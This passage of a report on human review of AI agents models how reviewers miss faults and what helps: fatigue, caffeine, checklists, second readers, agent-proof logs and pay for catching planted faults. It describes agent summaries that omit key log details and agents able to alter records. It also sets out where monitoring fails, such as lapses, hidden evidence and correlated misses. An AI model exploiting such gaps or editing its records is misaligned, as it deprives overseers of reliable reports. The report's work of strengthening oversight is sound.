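Specific warnings have the most direct experimental support. In an online experiment, Pereira and colleagues told half the participants after the fourth list which word the researchers had added to it. Among them, the share who included the added word fell from 78% on that list to 41% on the next. Among participants who received no warning, it fell only from 65% to 58%. The warned group were about as likely to include a genuine word as before (93% before and 90% after), so they had become better at telling added words from genuine ones rather than distrusting the whole list.

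Two in five participants were still fooled, even with a warning about something that had just happened to them. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes is vaguer and would probably help less. Showing reviewers recent cases in which a summary did not match its log would be closer to what the experiment tested.

Some indirect evidence supports unaided spot checks. In another experiment, Pereira and colleagues told half of 160 people that they would not have their list in the test, before showing them the words. Everyone got the list anyway, with a word added. Of those who had expected to rely on memory, 44% included the added word, compared with 66% of the others. Those who had expected to rely on memory were also better at identifying the added word afterwards (75% compared with 54%). They may have learned the words more thoroughly, or the list's unexpected return may have made them suspicious.

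In AI review, an unaided check could mean reading the log of a run and writing down a verdict before opening the summary. Reading complete runs is better than sampling scattered steps when a fault depends on two distant lines. If a reviewer reads 30 random steps out of 300, the chance of seeing both step 12 and step 240 is:

(30 ÷ 300) × (29 ÷ 299) ≈ 1%

Reading one run in ten in full takes the same average effort per run, but gives a 10% chance of seeing both steps.

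Notes written by the reviewer can preserve details that an agent's summary leaves out. The reminder experiments in the previous section support using notes to remember things, but they did not test whether notes protect against a false record, so that claim is based only on reasoning. Writing something down does not make a person good at spotting later changes to it, since the students had typed their own lists and still missed changes. Reviewers should therefore keep their notes where the agent can't alter them, and record the step number beside each one so they can return to the source.

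The case for records that the agent cannot edit is also an inference. If people seldom notice changes, preventing them makes more sense than asking reviewers to watch for them. An organisation can have separate software write the log and deny the agent permission to change it. It can also store a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one character. These measures protect existing entries, but they don't help if the software never recorded an event.

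The case for linking each line of a summary to its source in the log also rests on reasoning alone. Links would let a reviewer confirm in seconds that step 240 contains "412 sent". But every link in the billing summary could be correct even if the summary left out step 12's note about opt-outs. Software could list the user instructions, limits and error messages in the log that the summary doesn't link to. The reviewer would then have a short list of omissions to read, which should include the 37 customers.

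## How much each measure could change the number of missed faults

No study has counted how many fewer AI faults reviewers would miss with coffee, sleep or a checklist, so any estimate depends on assumptions. The illustration below uses 20 faults. Preventing lapses reduces the number missed by about one in ordinary conditions, and adding a second reader reduces it by about five. Neither measure helps if the reviewer never sees the evidence of a fault.

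### Why a test score is not a hit rate

A standardized mean difference (SMD) can't be added directly to d′, although both use standard deviations as their unit. An SMD uses the spread of scores, usually between people, while d′ uses the spread of evidence from one item to the next. In tired soldiers, caffeine improved vigilance by an SMD of 0.73. Adding that to a d′ of 2 would imply that a reviewer catches nearly three more faults out of 20. The trials don't support that estimate, because pressing a button sooner doesn't make faults easier to distinguish from sound outputs.

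Even an SMD for d′ would need to be multiplied by the standard deviation of d′ between reviewers to give the change in d′. If that standard deviation were 0.4, an SMD of 0.5 would mean a rise of 0.2.

Fatigue could realistically lower d′ by 0.2. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe an experiment in which 40 radiologists and trainees looked for fractures in 60 cases before and after a day's work. Their accuracy score fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Under signal detection theory, that is a fall in d′ from about 1.70 to 1.48.

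### Do PVT scores predict errors at work?

Psychomotor vigilance task (PVT) scores predict some errors in the laboratory. *Fitness for duty* (Basner and Rubinstein, 2011) tested 36 volunteers and found that a three-minute PVT predicted how badly fatigue would impair their screening of simulated luggage. In an earlier experiment, *Effects of Night Work, Sleep Loss and Time on Task* (Basner, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2008), 24 volunteers screened sets of 200 bags every two hours, including during 35 hours awake. Their accuracy fell and their false alarms rose overnight, and their hit rate also fell the next day.

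Professional screeners did better. Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, analysed 82,251 planted threats shown to 1,437 officers at a European airport. The officers' response speed varied with their body clock, but they caught about 95% of the threats, with no detectable difference between shifts. Their false alarm rate was only 0.31 percentage points higher on night shifts than on standard morning shifts. They usually screened for about 20 minutes at a time and often worked several similar shifts in a row, which may have protected their performance.

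*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) compared two rosters for trainee doctors in children's intensive care, one with shifts of 24 hours or more and one that limited shifts to 16 hours. *Extended Work Shifts and Neurobehavioral Performance in Resident-Physicians* (Rahman, Sullivan, Barger and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 6.8 attentional failures on the roster with long shifts and 2.9 on the other. Doctors' attentional failures were also associated with serious medical errors.

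Yet the doctors made more serious errors on the shorter shifts. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* attributes this to the number of patients each doctor had. When Rahman's team adjusted for workload, the error rate on the shorter shifts was about half that on the long ones (rate ratio 0.48, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.77). In an earlier single-hospital trial that kept workload constant, doctors made 36% fewer errors without 24-hour shifts. A company that shortens its reviewers' shifts without hiring more reviewers could therefore find that they miss more faults despite being more alert.

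Some employers already use the PVT to check whether staff are fit to work. *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test to aid in the selection* (Mollicone, Kan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 95,493 three-minute tests taken by air ambulance staff. Staff failed 4.5% of tests after less than four hours' sleep and 1.5% after seven to nine hours. But the study compared scores with sleep and time of day, not with mistakes at work, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes the test.

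### A model of missed faults

A simple model separates the reasons for missing a fault:

faults caught = N(1 − u)(1 − λ)H

N is the number of faults, and u is the share that nobody could detect from the evidence shown. The reviewer misses a share λ of the rest because of lapses. H is the hit rate of an attentive reviewer, which depends on d′ and the criterion c.

The table starts with the reviewer from the first section who had a d′ of 2, a c of 0.8 and 2,000 outputs to check, 20 of them faulty. Each later row changes one thing. With two readers, an output counts as flagged if either one flags it.

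| Reviewer | Caught if all faults are visible (u = 0) | Caught if 40% are hidden (u = 0.4) | Sound outputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lapses | 11.6 | 7.0 | 71 |
| Lapses on 2% of items | 11.4 | 6.8 | 70 |
| Lapses on 5% | 11.0 | 6.6 | 68 |
| Lapses on 10% | 10.4 | 6.3 | 64 |
| No lapses, d′ raised to 2.2 | 12.4 | 7.4 | 57 |
| No lapses, c lowered to 0.5 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 132 |
| Two independent readers, no lapses | 16.5 | 9.9 | 140 |

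If a reviewer lapses on a tenth of the items, removing every lapse reduces the number of missed faults by 1.2. Lowering the criterion reduces it further but nearly doubles the false alarms. Adding a second reader produces about as many false alarms as lowering the criterion and catches almost three more faults, but everything has to be read twice.

Lapse rates from Stepan's students give a rough idea of what caffeine might do. After a night awake, the students lapsed on about 13% of the roughly 95 signals in a ten-minute PVT when given a placebo, and about 10% when given caffeine. In the model, that difference raises the number of faults a reviewer catches from 10.1 to 10.4. Even this may overstate the benefit for someone auditing a finished log, who can respond a second late without missing a fault.

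Caffeine helps much more if the reviewer would otherwise fall asleep. The soldiers who watched a building at night estimated that they slept through 52% of each watch on a placebo and 17% on caffeine. If λ were equally high for a reviewer watching an agent live, the reviewer would catch 5.6 faults without caffeine and 9.7 with it. So in this model, the benefit of caffeine ranges from almost nothing to four more faults caught out of 20, depending mostly on whether the reviewer can stay awake without it.

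A note that reminds the reviewer of an earlier instruction should raise d′, while a checklist item that tells the reviewer to look for omissions might raise d′ or lower c. None of the experiments on AI review quantifies the effect of either aid.

### When the evidence is missing

If u is 0.4, eight of the 20 faults leave no trace in what the reviewer sees, so the reviewer can catch at most 12. The reviewer may see only the agent's closing report, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. The 40% is invented, but whatever the value of u, a reviewer can catch only the faults that leave a trace.

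Hidden evidence also makes the other measures less effective. Eliminating a 10% lapse rate then catches only 0.7 more faults, and adding a second reader catches 2.9 more instead of 4.9. Giving a single attentive reviewer the full log would raise the number caught from 7.0 to 11.6, provided they can read it as carefully as the report. This is a larger gain than a second reader provides and may cost less, although the log takes longer to read.

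### Readers who miss the same faults

The figure of 16.5 is correct only if the two readers' misses are independent, but in practice some faults are hard for everyone. If r is the correlation between the two readers' misses, the pair catches about 16.5 − 4.9r faults. The second reader catches 2.4 additional faults instead of 4.9 when r is 0.5, and none when r is 1.

A shared checklist can produce this kind of correlation. Suppose a checklist covers half the faults, and a reader who uses it catches 90% of those and 26% of the rest. Each reader still catches 11.6 faults. Together, two readers with the same checklist catch 14.4, because both tend to miss the unlisted ones. If the second reader's checklist covers the other half instead, they catch 18.5.

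Two readers who are tired on the same night will often lapse at different moments, so each can still catch some of what the other misses, but together they catch fewer faults than they would if rested. If each lapses on 2% of items when rested and 30% when tired, a rested pair catches 16.3 faults and a tired pair 12.9. Pairing one rested reader with one tired reader every night catches 14.9 each time, which is only slightly above the average of the other two figures but avoids the worst nights.

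### Paying for attention when faults are rare

As AI systems improve, reviewers find fewer faults in the same amount of reading. At three minutes per output, the reviewer who catches 11.6 of the 20 faults in 2,000 outputs reads for an average of 8.6 hours per fault caught. If the outputs contained only two faults and the reviewer caught the same share, the average would be 86 hours.

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. A company might then rationally leave the AI unsupervised, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

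The reason is that a lazy reviewer who approves everything is nearly always right. Suppose a company pays a reward R for each output that is correct in the end, a share p of the AI's outputs are faulty, and careful reading catches a share q of those. If careful reading costs the reviewer effort worth k per output, it pays only when:

R × p × q ≥ k, so R ≥ k ÷ (pq)

With k at 10p and q at 60%, the reward must be about £17 per output if one output in 100 is faulty, and about £167 if one in 1,000 is. The company pays it on almost every output, including those the AI got right by itself. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any pay rule, however elaborate, that depends only on the accuracy of the final outputs, the amount needed grows without limit as the fault rate p approaches zero.

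Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for catching planted faults. With one planted fault in every 50 outputs, a bonus of £8.33 per catch would make careful reading worthwhile in this example, however rare real faults became. It would cost the company an average of 10p per output. The scheme works only if reviewers can't tell planted faults from real ones, so they suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes or making small changes to its outputs.

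This assumes that reviewers read carefully only for money. The English mammography experts also had professional reasons to be careful, and incentives made no consistent difference in the greenhouse gas experiment. Pay may matter more for contract workers who approve commands for someone else's project.

Giving reviewers more to check may not help either. In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), sending a reviewer more agent actions eventually let more dangerous ones through, because Turan assumed that reviewers become less reliable as their load grows.

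### A trial that would replace these assumptions

A useful trial would recruit people who already review AI outputs and have them approve an agent's actions one at a time and audit finished logs. Researchers would plant faults based on the AI's past mistakes. Most should be ones that an attentive reviewer could recognise from the screen. A few should be blatant, such as a command to delete a customer database, because misses on those would give a rough estimate of λ. To estimate u, a separate panel could look for real faults with the complete record and unlimited time, then count how many left any trace in what reviewers normally see.

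The trial could test three measures at once. Each reviewer would work some sessions on caffeine and others on a placebo, in random order, both after a full night in bed and after a short one. Researchers would record each reviewer's usual caffeine intake, to separate a real benefit from relief of withdrawal. They would assign notes and a checklist to half the reviewers for the whole trial, since people can't forget a checklist they have learned. Workload should stay the same in every condition, given what happened in the intensive care trial. There is little reason to include prescription stimulants in a first trial, because they carry more risk and have shown little advantage over caffeine.

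Testing the effect of a second reader would not require a separate experimental condition. If two people independently review every item, researchers can combine their verdicts afterwards and measure how often both miss the same fault.

The main outcomes would be hits and false alarms, from which researchers can calculate d′ and c. They should also record time per item, confidence and sleep on the following night. A PVT score before each session would let them test, for the first time, whether the PVT predicts missed AI faults. Tracking accuracy through each session would also help modellers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends cases to a person or an AI according to how tired the person is likely to be, but the study had to simulate the fatigue.

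The hardest part is the number of faults. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in hit rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

| Change to detect | Hit rate | Planted faults per condition | Outputs per condition, with one planted fault in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses fall from 13% to 10% | 50% → 52% | 13,000 | 650,000 |
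| d′ rises from 2 to 2.2 | 58% → 62% | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| c falls from 0.8 to 0.5 | 58% → 69% | 290 | 14,500 |
| Second independent reader | 58% → 82% | 50 | 2,500 |

These numbers are based on the assumption that every decision is independent. Comparing each reviewer's results across conditions removes some of the noise, but reviewers respond differently to caffeine or short sleep, which adds some back, so the trial would also need many reviewers. Laboratory studies are usually far smaller. The six radiology experiments reanalysed in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) each had 8 to 22 readers and 27 to 100 cases.

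Researchers could save time by planting more faults. Basner's team put a weapon in a quarter of the bags, and at that rate 2,500 faults would require only 10,000 outputs. But because of the prevalence effect, the results might not apply to a job where faults are rare.

Approval prompts are a better place to start than log audits. At ten seconds each, 650,000 prompts per condition would take about 1,800 hours, so 100 reviewers could each complete both the caffeine and placebo conditions in 36 hours. Auditing 125,000 logs at half an hour each would take 62,500 hours per condition. Only a large company could collect that much data, and only from work its reviewers were already doing.
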